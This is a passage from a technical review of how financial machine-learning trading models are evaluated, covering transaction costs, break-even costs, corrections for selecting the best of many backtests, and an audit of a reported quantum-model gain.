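Ridge regression trades about four times as much as the LSTM and has half the volatility, so its Sharpe ratio falls more than eight times as fast as costs rise. Its Sharpe ratio is the highest by almost 3 without costs, equal to the LSTM's at 20 basis points and far behind at 30. At 50 basis points, the transformer ranks first. The ordinary regression ranks second before costs, although costs of little more than 10 basis points would eliminate its profit.

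*Model Comparison with Transaction Costs* (2023) found a similar bias in tests of asset-pricing models, which explain returns using a few portfolios called factors. Ignoring costs favoured models whose factors were expensive to trade. After costs, a five-factor model by Fama and French had a significantly higher squared Sharpe ratio than two rivals that had looked strong before costs.

Costs can also increase the leading model's advantage. *Residual Learning in Empirical Asset Pricing* (2026) compares ordinary neural networks with residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers. The residual networks' lead widened as the cost rose from 10 to 50 basis points, even though the two kinds had similar turnover. By the formula, this could happen if the residual networks' portfolios were somewhat more volatile or traded slightly less.

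Turnover depends partly on the trading rule. A decile rule sells a stock as soon as it leaves the top tenth, even if it might return the next day. Novy-Marx and Velikov (2015), in *A Taxonomy of Anomalies and their Trading Costs*, found that the most effective way to reduce trading costs was to set a stricter standard for buying a stock than for keeping it. With such measures, most of the strategies they studied with turnover below 50% a month still earned significant returns after costs, but few with higher turnover did.

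### The break-even cost

The break-even cost is the cost per unit traded at which the average net return is zero:

c* = μ / V.

The break-even cost equals the total gross excess return divided by the total value traded. In the worked example, this is 10% / 50.4 = 19.8 basis points for model A and 11% / 75.6 = 14.6 basis points for model B. A strategy loses money when its break-even cost is below the real cost. Lin and colleagues' 100 trading agents, for instance, had an edge of 1.50 basis points a day against costs of 2.81.

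Readers can often work out the break-even cost from two published Sharpe ratios, because the net ratio falls in a nearly straight line as costs rise. *Do Candlestick Charts Suffice?* (2026) reports a long-short portfolio with a ratio of 3.37 before costs and 2.48 at 5 basis points. The first 5 basis points reduce the ratio by 0.89, so it should reach zero at 5 × 3.37 / 0.89 = 18.9 basis points. The paper's own figure is 18.86. At 15 basis points, which is below break-even, the portfolio still earned 8% a year, but this return was no longer significantly different from zero.

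Turnover and trading costs must be measured on the same basis. Replacing a tenth of a portfolio means selling 10% and buying 10%, which is 10% one-way turnover but 20% two-way turnover. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reports one-way turnover but calculates the break-even cost from two-way turnover, because its cost applies to each side of the trade. Dividing by one-way turnover would double the apparent break-even cost. *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, whose reference implementation breaks even at 7.4 basis points, warns that averaging break-even costs over only the profitable runs gives a flattering figure.

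A model with a high break-even cost isn't necessarily the better choice. The table of futures results from Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues gives each model's return and annual turnover at a volatility of about 10%. The break-even costs and net ratios below are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Gross Sharpe ratio | Annual turnover (times capital) | Break-even cost (bp) | Net ratio at 1 bp | Net ratio at 2 bp |
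|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSTM | 2.40 | 967 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| xLSTM | 1.79 | 483 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| iTransformer | 0.38 | 36 | 10.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The iTransformer has the highest break-even cost of the three models because it hardly trades, but it is clearly the worst at a cost of 1 basis point, which Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues consider typical for these futures. The other two swap places at about 1.3 basis points, so a difference of a fraction of a basis point can change which one leads, despite a gap of 0.61 before costs.

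Saly-Kaufmann and colleagues nevertheless say that the ranking of the leading models is essentially unchanged as trading costs rise from 0 to 5 basis points, with VLSTM still first. That doesn't fit their table, because at 5 basis points VLSTM's turnover would cost 48% a year, twice its gross return. They may have measured turnover differently in the two calculations.

They also calculated break-even costs for individual futures. For VLSTM, excluding a few contracts that lost money before costs, these ranged from 0.04 basis points for the two-year US Treasury note to 31 for lumber. The note's price moves so little that volatility scaling requires very large positions in it, and the model traded more than 2,000 times capital a year. Lumber futures are expensive to trade, so their high break-even cost is less reassuring than it looks.

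### The same trades with and without costs

*QuantCortex* isolates the effect of costs by keeping every portfolio decision fixed and changing only the accounting. It tests four strategies on nine US sector funds and ten country funds from January 2018 to December 2025:

- Trend holds every fund that rose over the past year.
- Momentum buys the three funds with the highest returns over the past year, leaving out the latest month.
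- Reversal buys up to three of the funds that fell most over the past five days.
- Boosted trees, a machine-learning model, buys up to three funds with the highest positive forecasts for the next month.

Each strategy decides once a month and trades at the next day's close. The standard calculation charges 13 basis points on all purchases and sales. Each figure for boosted trees is the average of five seeds.

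The table gives the Sharpe ratios, with ranks in brackets. The last column contains a deliberate timing error, explained below.

| Funds and strategy | Traded per year (times capital) | After costs | Without costs | With timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sectors: trend | 4.39 | 0.494 (3) | 0.525 (4) | 0.526 (2) |
| Sectors: momentum | 5.26 | 0.596 (1) | 0.630 (1) | 0.572 (1) |
| Sectors: reversal | 13.79 | 0.439 (4) | 0.531 (3) | 0.055 (4) |
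| Sectors: boosted trees | 12.64 | 0.529 (2) | 0.606 (2) | 0.409 (3) |
| Countries: trend | 4.89 | −0.018 (4) | 0.022 (4) | 0.044 (3) |
| Countries: momentum | 5.20 | 0.329 (1) | 0.364 (2) | 0.313 (1) |
| Countries: reversal | 13.91 | 0.197 (3) | 0.297 (3) | −0.186 (4) |
| Countries: boosted trees | 13.13 | 0.314 (2) | 0.413 (1) | 0.244 (2) |

Removing trading costs makes one pair of strategies swap ranks in each set of funds. In country funds, boosted trees trade two and a half times as much as momentum. Their Sharpe ratio is 0.015 lower than momentum's after costs and 0.049 higher without them, so the two would tie at a charge of about 10 basis points. In sector funds, reversal moves ahead of trend by only 0.006 when costs are removed.

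Leaving out costs raises the average annual return by 0.57 to 1.81 percentage points. The increase is smallest for trend in sector funds and largest for reversal in country funds. All eight 95% intervals for this increase are above zero, whether the bootstrap uses blocks of 5, 21 or 63 days. These intervals treat the trained models as fixed.

The effect of costs is easy to measure because the calculations with and without costs use almost the same holdings on the same days, so nearly all the random variation in returns cancels. Much less cancels between two different strategies. If boosted trees and momentum had a correlation of 0.9, the paired formula would give a standard error of about 0.16 for the difference between their ratios over eight years, so neither the lead of 0.015 nor the lead of 0.049 would be evidence that one strategy is better. The result also varies with the seed, as two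 of the five country runs beat momentum after costs.

A separate part of the study measures both kinds of uncertainty for an older strategy that switches weekly among six funds. Costs reduced its return by 1.76 percentage points a year, with an interval from 1.41 to 2.12. The difference between its average return after costs and that of cash was −0.26 points, with an interval from −4.29 to 3.82, more than eleven times as wide. Researchers can therefore estimate the effect of a given charge quite precisely even when they can't tell whether the strategy beats cash.

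### Cash income and the timing of returns

Two other conventions can matter as much as the trading charge. One is the return on uninvested money, which the standard calculation takes from SHV, a fund of short-term US Treasury securities. Setting this income to zero hardly affects momentum, which is almost always fully invested. It hurts reversal more, because reversal holds an average of 22% of its capital in cash with sector funds and 29% with country funds. For five of the eight combinations of strategy and fund set, the interval for the change in return is entirely below zero.

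The treatment of cash has a large effect on the weekly strategy's Sharpe ratio because the strategy held only cash for 47% of the test. A paper could report any of three ratios for the same trades: −0.04 with the standard calculation, −0.31 if cash earns no return but the calculation still subtracts the return on SHV, or 0.11 if cash is left out as both income and benchmark.

The other convention sets when a new holding starts to earn returns. A model that uses today's closing price can't earn today's return, but a programming error can easily credit it with that return. Suppose fund X rises from 100 to 110 today, fund Y falls from 100 to 90, and neither price changes afterwards. Buying either fund at the close should earn nothing, but the error gives a rule that buys the winner a 10% gain and a rule that buys the loser a 10% loss.

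The last column of the table shows the same effect in real data. Reversal buys funds that have just fallen, so the error lowers its average return by about seven percentage points a year in both sets. Trend does slightly better with the error, but the intervals for its change in return include zero. Here the error would have made a competitor look worse, although using information from the future is usually thought to inflate results.

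### A charge on holdings instead of trades

Rahimikia and colleagues tested their models with costs that don't depend on how much a model trades. Each day they deducted 20 or 40 basis points of the value of every position, including positions carried over from the day before. They scaled the positions so that long and short positions together added up to 100% of capital, so the smaller charge lowers every model's annual return by about 50 percentage points.

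CatBoost with 252 days of input had a Sharpe ratio of 6.72 before costs, −0.60 after the smaller charge and −7.92 after the larger one. The ratio was 0.09 in a third scenario, which used published cost estimates of 11.21 basis points for large companies and 21.27 for small ones.

These scenarios are harsher when fewer positions change each day. If a portfolio replaces half its positions, it sells 50% and buys 50%, so a charge on trades would cost the same as the charge on holdings. If it replaces a tenth, the charge on holdings is five times too high.

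The fixed charges lower every model's return by the same amount, so they can't show which models trade less, but they can still change the ranking when models differ in volatility. Rahimikia and colleagues trained two versions of TimesFM, a neural forecasting model, on returns from many countries. One version also learned from company characteristics and the other from artificial data. With 512 days of input, the first version had a Sharpe ratio of 7.62 before costs and the second 7.07. After the charge of 20 basis points, the ratios were −0.07 and 0.06. The second version had a slightly higher return, but its higher volatility gave it the lower ratio before costs. Subtracting 50 percentage points from both returns left the second version's just above zero and the first's just below, regardless of how much each version traded.

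*Integrating Inductive Biases in Transformers via Distillation for Financial Time Series Forecasting* (2026) takes a similar shortcut by subtracting the same annual cost from every model in a market. The cost is 3.12% in China, 0.20% in Japan and zero in the United States.

### What trading costs consist of

Those three figures cover only explicit fees, such as commissions and exchange charges. In China these fees are about 0.6 basis points for a purchase and 5.6 for a sale. In the United States they are near zero, but trading still costs money because traders pay most of the cost through the price at which they buy or sell.

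At any moment, a share costs slightly more to buy than a trader would get for selling it. This gap is called the spread, and a trader who accepts these prices pays about half of it on each trade. *Generative AI for Stock Selection* (2026) reports a median half-spread of 2.3 basis points for its stocks, and an average of 4.0 when larger trades count for more.

Large buy orders push the price up and large sell orders push it down, an effect called market impact. The same study estimates this at 8.4 basis points per trade for a portfolio of $100 million. That brings the total cost to 12.4 basis points and lowers the Sharpe ratio from 1.57 to 0.78. A flat charge of 3 basis points, the study's rule of thumb elsewhere, would have lowered the ratio only to about 1.4.

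In this cost model, impact grows with the square root of the position, so quadrupling the capital doubles the impact to 16.8 basis points. That brings the total cost to 20.8 basis points, not far below the strategy's break-even cost of 25.4. According to the study, the strategy remains profitable up to about $500 million. Its Sharpe ratio should therefore be reported with the amount invested.

**Short-selling fees.** A short seller pays a fee on the borrowed shares for as long as the position is open, so it is right to model this cost as a charge on holdings, but at a far lower rate than 20 basis points a day. PostTrade 360's *Securities lending revenues up 15%, finds S&P Global* (2026) gives an average fee of 51 basis points a year across all kinds of securities in July 2026. If short positions equal capital, that fee lowers the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio with 10% volatility by 0.05.

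Borrowing fees vary widely around the average. S&P Global (2026) classifies securities with fees of up to 35 basis points as general collateral and those above 150 as special. Portfolios built from model forecasts may tend to short the expensive ones. *Anomalies and Their Short-Sale Costs* finds that, across 162 known patterns in stock returns, the average long-short portfolio earned 0.14% a month before borrowing fees and −0.01% after them. Without the 12% of observations that had high fees, the portfolios weren't profitable even before fees.

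Ordinary trading costs had already removed most of the profit from such patterns. Chen and Velikov, in *Zeroing In on the Expected Returns of Anomalies*, estimate that an investor should expect about 4 basis points a month from the average pattern after paying the spread. That figure excludes market impact and short-selling fees, and they put the fees alone at roughly 10 to 20 basis points a month.

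A flat charge doesn't reflect these differences, so it favours models that trade in assets that are expensive to trade. For example, Rahimikia and colleagues found that among the smallest quarter of US companies, CatBoost had a gross Sharpe ratio of 12.69, compared with 10.99 for Chronos, a pretrained model that they trained on financial data. Among the largest quarter, which are usually much cheaper to trade, CatBoost's ratio was 0.16 and Chronos's was 0.82. CatBoost's overall lead came from the small companies' stocks, where a real investor would have the most trouble collecting the profit.

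Size limits can have a similar effect. Zhang and colleagues simulated a $100 million portfolio with limits on each position and on exposure to industries and the whole market. All five models they tested this way had negative Sharpe ratios at a trading cost of 20 basis points. Ridge regression and the LSTM had both reached 0.60 at that cost with the simple decile rule.

### When a gross ratio is enough

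A test that leaves out trading costs can be conclusive when a model fails it, because a strategy that loses money before costs would lose more after them. A good Sharpe ratio before costs can also be evidence that the forecasts contain information, even if nobody could trade on it profitably.

Leaving out trading costs is safest for a ranking when the model with the higher gross Sharpe ratio also trades less relative to its volatility, because no flat charge can then reverse the order. The order is also fairly safe when the charge that would make the two net ratios equal is far above any realistic cost, as it would be for two models that differ greatly in gross return but little in turnover.

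*TradingMoE* (2026) plots returns at trading costs from 0 to 50 basis points. The proposed system breaks even at about 28 basis points, while its two strongest active competitors, which have comparable turnover, break even at 13 to 14. At 10 basis points the system still earns 36.3%, more than the best competitor earns at zero cost. The choice of cost therefore can't explain its lead over those competitors in this test, although above 30 basis points every active strategy does worse than the NASDAQ index.

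A paper that reports only gross ratios should at least give each model's volatility and the value it trades per year, and state whether that value counts one side of a trade or both. A reader can then calculate the net ratio at any flat cost, the break-even cost, and the cost at which two models swap ranks. Estimating market impact also requires the assumed portfolio size and the assets' trading volume. The paper should also state what uninvested cash earns and when a new position starts to earn returns, because readers can't work out either from the Sharpe ratio.

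## What picking the best of many trials adds

When researchers try many versions of a model and report the Sharpe ratio of the best one, that ratio is too high on average, even after realistic trading costs. Each version's measured ratio is its true ratio plus some good or bad luck, and the version with the highest measured ratio has usually had good luck, which won't carry over to new data.

A trial is a configuration whose result the researchers saw before choosing which to report. A configuration with no edge has a 5% chance of passing a test at the 5% level. With 10 independent trials that have no edge, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%, and with 50 it is 92%.

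### The expected maximum

Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, give a formula for how high the best of M worthless, independent strategies will score on average. In standard errors, it is about

E(M) = (1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/M) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(M × e))

where γ is 0.5772 (the Euler–Mascheroni constant), e is 2.718, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For 50 trials, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 2.05 and 2.44, so E(50) = 0.4228 × 2.05 + 0.5772 × 2.44 = 2.28. Over two years of daily data, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of 1/√2 = 0.71. The best of 50 worthless strategies will therefore have an annual ratio of about 2.28 × 0.71 = 1.6.

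| Independent trials | 1 year | 2 years | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.57 | 1.11 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 1.61 | 1.02 | 0.72 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 1.79 | 1.13 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 2.30 | 1.46 | 1.03 |

Bailey and colleagues also rearrange the formula to get a minimum backtest length. With five years of data, a researcher who tries more than 45 independent configurations should expect one to have a Sharpe ratio of at least 1 by luck alone.

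The formula is accurate when its assumptions hold. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* simulated 500 independent worthless strategies and found that the largest score, positive or negative, averaged 3.26 standard errors, compared with a theoretical value of 3.27.

Versions of one forecasting model are rarely independent. If every pair has returns with correlation ρ, part of their luck is shared and can't help one version beat another. Over T years, the best version will beat the average version by about

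E(M) × √[(1 − ρ) / T]

even if all the versions are equally good. With 20 versions, a correlation of 0.9 and four years of data, this is 1.90 × 0.16 = 0.30. A team that tunes its own model this way and runs an equally good competitor only once should therefore expect to report an improvement of 0.3.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, correct for selection and for non-normal returns together. They use the probabilistic Sharpe ratio, but replace its benchmark of zero with the ratio that luck would be expected to produce:

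DSR = PSR(S₀), with S₀ = √V × E(M)

where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials.

Suppose the best of 50 trials has an annual ratio of 2.0 over 504 days, its returns are normal, and the spread of annual ratios across trials, √V, is 0.71. The daily ratio is 0.126 and the daily benchmark is 1.61 / 15.87 = 0.101. The difference is 0.55 standard errors, so the deflated Sharpe ratio is Φ(0.55) = 0.71. Against a benchmark of zero, the same record would score 0.998. Researchers usually require 0.95, so this strategy would fail.

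The best of 50 independent worthless strategies would have about an 11% chance of reaching a Sharpe ratio of 2.0 in two years. That chance is the p-value. The remaining 29% is not a p-value, because its benchmark is the average Sharpe ratio that the best worthless strategy would reach.

*From Cointegration to Out-of-Sample Failure* (2026) applied the method to 901 versions of a rule for trading PepsiCo shares against Coca-Cola shares. The best version had an annual ratio of 0.28 and a deflated ratio of 0.423, so it did slightly worse than the benchmark. The benchmark was only a little above 0.28, presumably because the 901 versions had similar ratios. If their spread had equalled the sampling error of one ratio, the benchmark would have been that low only with more than a century of data.

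### The two weak inputs

The deflated ratio depends heavily on the spread across trials. In the example with 50 trials, a spread of 0.35 raises the ratio from 0.71 to 0.95, and a spread of 1.0 lowers it to 0.35, even though the winning strategy's returns are the same.

A wide spread in the strategies' results may come from differences in quality or from noise. The deflated ratio treats all of the spread as noise, so adding some very bad strategies to the list makes the best one look less convincing.

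Correlation among trials affects both inputs to the benchmark. Gençay (2026) found in *Can a search hold its own bar?* that about 100 trials in a search can amount to only 6 to 8 independent ones, while near-copies of a mediocre strategy reduce the measured spread and so lower the benchmark.

The right correction for correlated trials depends on the pattern of correlation. If 50 trials are ten copies each of five strategies, the right count is five. But if every pair of trials has the same correlation ρ, the correlation has already multiplied the measured spread of Sharpe ratios by √(1 − ρ), and reducing the count as well would correct for it twice.

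Many studies lack the records to calculate either input properly. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) estimated the spread from seven variants of its selling rule, the only trials it could rerun, although earlier trials had also varied the buying rule. *QuantCortex* had an incomplete history and reported only ordinary estimates and intervals, which apply to the strategies in the study. This is more honest than guessing the count, but it doesn't correct for selection.

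### Whether random seeds are trials

If a paper reports its best seed, every seed counts as a trial. Ten configurations with five seeds each make 50 trials, but the effective number is lower because runs of the same configuration are usually correlated.

There is a strong case for not counting seeds as separate trials when a paper reports the average of all of them, because nobody has chosen among them. The average is also less noisy than a single run. If the Sharpe ratios of five runs have a correlation of 0.8, their average has 92% of the standard error of one run. Over two years, the best of ten worthless configurations, each averaged over five seeds, would then score about 1.0 by luck, compared with up to 1.6 for the best of 50 single runs.

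Averaging over seeds doesn't remove the selection among configurations or the luck of the test dates, which all the runs share. A team can also reintroduce selection through the seeds, by dropping a run that "failed to converge" or adding seeds until the average looks good. It should therefore fix the number of seeds and the rule for excluding runs in advance. Ten configurations with five averaged seeds each then count as ten trials.

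### Other corrections and what they control

| Method | What it tests or limits | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| White's Reality Check | Whether any candidate beats the benchmark | All candidates' returns |
| Hansen's test | The same, with less influence from very poor candidates | All candidates' returns |
| Romano–Wolf step-down | Which candidates beat the benchmark, limiting the chance of any false discovery | All candidates' returns |
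| Bonferroni and Holm | Which results are significant, limiting the chance of any false discovery | A p-value for each trial |
| Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli | Which results are significant, limiting the expected share of false discoveries | A p-value for each trial |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | How often the winner on some dates is below the median on others | All candidates' returns |

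**Bootstrap tests.** White's test creates artificial histories by resampling dates for all the candidates together, as Ledoit and Wolf's bootstrap does for two. It first subtracts each candidate's average advantage over the benchmark, so that no candidate has an advantage on average in these histories. It then records the best candidate's advantage in each history. The p-value is the share of histories in which that advantage is at least as large as the best one in the real data. Resampling whole dates preserves the correlations between candidates, so researchers don't need to estimate an effective number of trials.

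Adding very poor strategies to White's test can make it harder for a good one to pass. Hansen's test addresses this by ignoring candidates that are clearly worse than the benchmark. Pav (2019), in *Conditional inference on the asset with maximum Sharpe ratio*, gives a version of this rule that, for two years of daily data, ignores candidates more than about 1.9 standard errors below the benchmark.

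Both tests show only that at least one candidate has an edge. The Romano–Wolf procedure identifies which ones. It removes the candidates that pass, recalculates the threshold for those that remain, and repeats this until no more pass.

**Haircuts.** Harvey and Liu (2015), in *Backtesting*, convert the corrected p-value back into a Sharpe ratio. For M independent tests, the correction is

corrected p = 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ.

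A strategy with an annual Sharpe ratio of 0.75 over 20 years has a p-value of 0.0008. Adjusting for 200 tests raises it to 0.15, the p-value that a single test would give for a ratio of 0.32, so the adjustment cuts the ratio by almost 60%. For a ratio of 1.5, the same calculation gives about 1.3, a reduction of roughly 15%. Harvey and Liu therefore argue that the common practice of halving every backtested ratio is too lenient for weak results and too harsh for strong ones.

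The number of strategies that pass also depends on which kind of error the correction limits. Harvey and Liu give an example in which six strategies have p-values of 0.005, 0.009, 0.0128, 0.0135, 0.045 and 0.06. The Bonferroni method multiplies each by six, which leaves only one below 0.05. Holm's method multiplies the smallest by six, the next by five and so on, which leaves two. Four pass under the Benjamini–Hochberg–Yekutieli method, because it allows a few false discoveries among many true ones. An investor who spreads money over many strategies may accept that, but a paper with one headline model needs the stricter standard of Bonferroni or Holm.

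**Probability of backtest overfitting.** This method tests the process of picking a winner. Gencay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, uses the standard algorithm:

1. Make a table of returns with a row for each date and a column for each candidate.
2. Cut the dates into 16 blocks.
3. Choose eight blocks for selection and keep the other eight for testing. There are 12,870 ways to do this.
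4. Find the candidate with the highest Sharpe ratio in the selection blocks.
5. Find that candidate's relative rank ω in the test blocks, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and calculate λ = ln[ω / (1 − ω)].
6. Repeat for every split. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which λ is zero or below, so that the winner is no better than the median.

*Trained, Frozen, or Absent* reports a probability of 0.58 for its 11 versions of a stock-ranking model. Equally good versions would typically score around 0.5, so the 0.58 is no evidence that picking the best one helps. It also doesn't show that the versions are worthless, since 11 equally profitable ones would give a similar figure.

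None of these methods detects leaked information. Gencay deliberately built a strategy that used future prices. It had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and passed both the deflated ratio and the overfitting test because its advantage was large in every period.

### Estimating the winner's true ratio

A corrected test can show that the winner probably has some edge, but an investor also wants to know how large it is. Pav's 2019 method takes account of the fact that the winner had to beat the runner-up. With independent strategies, the one-sided p-value for a true ratio of zero is

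[1 − Φ(z₁)] / [1 − Φ(z₂)]

where z₁ and z₂ are the measured ratios of the winner and the runner-up, divided by their standard error. Suppose the winner has an annual ratio of 2.0 over two years. If the runner-up has 1.0, the p-value is 0.03. If it has 1.9, the p-value is 0.65.

The method had about the right error rate in Pav's simulations, and it can also produce confidence intervals. But it often misses a real edge when several strategies are similarly good. When 100 strategies all had a true annual Sharpe ratio of 2.4 and four years of data, it detected the winner's edge only about half the time.

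Pav (2026), in *Post-Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios*, compared ways of estimating the winner's true ratio and recommends the James–Stein estimator, which pulls the winner towards the average of all M trials:

estimate = average + s × (best − average)

where s = 1 − [(M − 2)/T] / Q, or zero if that is negative. Q is the sum of the squared differences between each trial's annual ratio and the average, and T is the number of years.

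Suppose 50 trials over two years have an average ratio of 0.2, a standard deviation of 0.8 and a best ratio of 2.0. Then Q = 49 × 0.8² = 31.4 and s = 1 − 24/31.4 = 0.23, so the estimate for the best trial is 0.2 + 0.23 × 1.8 = 0.62. If the standard deviation were 0.7, sampling error could explain all the differences, and the estimate would fall to the average, 0.2. A wider spread therefore raises the James–Stein estimate, which counts spread beyond the sampling error as real differences in skill, but lowers the deflated Sharpe ratio.

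Pav also tested whether the estimates could rank winners from different searches. He varied the number of strategies, the length of the data and the spread of true ratios across 60,000 simulations. The James–Stein estimates had a rank correlation of 0.76 with the true ratios, compared with 0.21 for the uncorrected ratios. Subtracting the expected maximum gave 0.62, and Pav does not recommend it. He also advises against estimates based on his 2019 approach, which become extreme when the top two strategies have similar Sharpe ratios.

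The recommendation changes when the correlations between strategies are high. With correlations between 0.75 and 0.9, the uncorrected ratios did best, with a rank correlation of 0.46 against 0.32 for James–Stein. Pav's estimators did not account for the correlation, so they corrected too much, adjusting for shared luck that had not affected the choice. Variants of one neural network may well be in this range. If so, the best variant's ratio needs little correction for selection, though it still has the full sampling error of its test period.

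### A study with 545 logged trials

In *Thinking Fast, Trading Late*, Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models that read company news can predict the returns of S&P 500 stocks, and kept an unusually complete record. They chose models and filters on 2025 data, fixed their plan in writing, and then opened the test data once. The test data ran from January to July 2026.

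Their log held 545 trials, including every filter, model, baseline and trading strategy they had evaluated. Most trials had produced information coefficients or error scores, not Sharpe ratios, so the researchers could not measure the spread of ratios and used the theoretical sampling variance instead. With 139 test days, the benchmark was E(545) / √138 = 3.08 / 11.75 = 0.26 a day, or about 4.1 a year.

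No strategy came close. The highest Sharpe ratio before costs was 1.88, but it fell to −0.38 at a cost of 10 basis points per trade. The highest ratio after costs was 1.50, for a strategy that traded on only a few days, and its deflated ratio was 0.024.

Counting 545 trials is probably too strict for this test, because most of the selection used earlier data, and luck in 2025 can't inflate a result from 2026. But the result is negative however the trials are counted. Counting only the 12 strategies in the main results table would lower the benchmark to about 2.2 a year and raise the best deflated ratio to roughly 0.29, still far below 0.95. Even with only one trial, a Sharpe ratio of 1.50 over 139 days is just 1.1 standard errors above zero.

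Dehkordi and colleagues then searched for conditions under which the models worked better, which brought the number of logged trials to 1,620. Of 75 combinations of model and condition, eight passed a strict rule on two quarters of 2025. Trading versions had Sharpe ratios of up to 6.8 before costs in the second quarter. A Sharpe ratio measured over a quarter with 59 trading days has a standard error of about 2.1, so the best of 75 independent worthless strategies would score about 5.0 on average. On the 2026 data, every trading version lost money after costs.

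The researchers conclude that the market had already priced in the news by the time anyone could trade on it at the opening price. They advise others to make selections using only validation data, settle the plan before looking at the test data, and deflate results to account for every logged trial.

### Selection that the trial count misses

Researchers often count the models they trained but not the other choices they made after seeing results. Five models, four sets of features, three trading rules and two test windows make 120 combinations. If these were independent, the best would have a Sharpe ratio of about 1.8 over two years by luck.

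A team may try several trading rules on the same forecasts, such as decile portfolios, volatility scaling and various thresholds, then report the one that worked. The team that tested the t0 models did this with electricity prices.

A team can raise its Sharpe ratio by choosing the test window, for example by starting after a bad year or leaving out a crisis as "unrepresentative". If it reports only the best of five years, the expected reported ratio for a worthless strategy is about 1.2.

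Training programs usually save several versions of a network, called checkpoints, during training. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest Sharpe ratio on the test dates makes each one a trial, even if the paper describes a single run. Lin and colleagues avoided this by choosing on three separate validation years.

A held-out test period solves the problem only if researchers use it once. Bailey and colleagues object that the hold-out method doesn't account for how many models a team tried, and that researchers often had access to the full data. They praise two researchers who presented a strategy at a conference and promised to publish its results on the next six months of data, which nobody could have used to tune the strategy.

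### Whether the corrections are too strict

Critics have a good case against a rigid threshold for the deflated ratio. With 50 independent trials and two years of data, a deflated ratio of 0.95 requires an annual ratio of about 2.8. The best of 50 worthless strategies reaches 2.8 only about 0.2% of the time, so the test is much stricter than the usual 5% standard, for which the Bonferroni method would require about 2.2. A strategy with a true ratio of 1 has less than a 1% chance of reaching 2.8 in two years, so failing the test is almost no evidence that a strategy is worthless.

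The deflated ratio can also fail to rank strategies because many get the same score. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (Santoni, Jouanne and Scullin, 2026) examined 359,062 backtests on a commercial platform. Depending on the type of strategy, 60% to 95% had a deflated ratio recorded as exactly zero. The researchers, who developed the platform's own robustness score, therefore rank strategies by how many standard errors they are from the benchmark. In simulations, the deflated ratio alone separated strategies with a real edge from lucky ones almost perfectly. But on new market data, their combined score had no significant relationship with later performance, perhaps because few of the strategies had any edge.

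The correction is still useful when nobody knows the true number of trials, because the expected maximum grows slowly as trials are added. Going from 50 to 500 trials raises the two-year benchmark only from 1.6 to 2.2. Leaving out the correction amounts to assuming that there was only one trial.

Researchers can also report the largest number of trials at which a result would still be significant. An annual ratio of 2.0 over two years has a one-sided p-value of 0.0023, so under the Bonferroni method it stays significant at the 5% level for up to 21 trials. If it is the best of 30 variants that are close to independent, the evidence is too weak. A team that fixed one model and one trading rule before the test can count one trial.

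## How to judge a small reported gain

A published gain can have several of these problems at once, and researchers rarely go back to check. In November 2026, one team audited a large gain it had reported from adding a quantum circuit to a stock-ranking network. The same checks work on much smaller gains, even when a reader has only a results table.

### A 72% gain over 22 days

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum Temporal Convolutional Neural Networks for Cross-Sectional Equity Return Prediction*, ranked Tokyo stocks with a neural network that contains a small quantum circuit, simulated on an ordinary computer. An encoder, the conventional part of the network, condenses each stock's recent prices and trading volumes into eight numbers. The circuit computes a ninth number from these, and the last layers convert all nine into a score. A portfolio buys the 200 highest-scoring stocks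 and shorts the 200 lowest-scoring ones.

The portfolio had a Sharpe ratio of 0.538 ± 0.042. The best conventional baseline, a Transformer, had 0.313 ± 0.036, so the reported gain was 72%.

The ± probably measures the spread between training runs. The results table mentions five independent runs, and elsewhere the paper defines ± as the standard deviation across five runs, although the later audit describes the headline figure as the result of a single seed. Either way, the ± doesn't include the sampling error from the choice of test dates. With 22 daily returns, an annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of √(252/22) ≈ 3.4, about 80 times 0.042.

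The 22 dates were every 11th trading day over about a year, because simulating the circuit was too slow to use every day. Spreading the dates out covers more market conditions, but the standard error still depends on the number of returns.

It is also unclear whether the ratio is daily or annual. Chen and colleagues define it as annual, but the audit found that their public code leaves out the factor of √252. On the same dates, that code gives 0.33 rather than 0.538, and a daily ratio of 0.33 would be 5.2 when annualized.

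The published error figures fit a daily Sharpe ratio much better than an annual one. If all the runs were equally good, a spread of 0.042 between their ratios over 22 days would require a correlation between their returns of 0.9998 for annual ratios, but only 0.96 for daily ones. Chen and colleagues also report a p-value of 0.027 for the gap over the Transformer, from Ledoit and Wolf's test. That would require the returns of two quite different models to have a correlation of 0.9995 if the ratios are annual, but only about 0.91 if they are daily.

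The quantum model's Sharpe ratio of 0.538 is much stronger evidence if it is daily than if it is annual. The t-statistic of the model's average return is 2.5 with a daily ratio and 0.16 with an annual one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that 22 days give limited power, and estimate that about 45 days would give a 90% chance of detecting the gap between the models. If the gap were 0.225 a year and the models' returns had a correlation of 0.9, the same chance would require more than 40 years of data.

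### The same predictions over 241 days

The audit, *Trained, Frozen, or Absent*, scored the original models' saved predictions on 241 trading days, from December 2020 to December 2021. The quantum model still ranked first, with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.80, compared with 0.46 for the Transformer. But the quantum model's 95% interval ran from −0.03 to 3.79, with a p-value of 0.07, and its deflated Sharpe ratio was 0.54, below the usual requirement of 0.95.

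The quantum model also had the lowest information coefficient of the nine models, 0.0016. Four others had coefficients significantly above zero, yet three of them lost money before costs and the fourth had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.13. The quantum model could be good at picking only the extreme stocks, but with a p-value of 0.07, luck is at least as good an explanation for its result.

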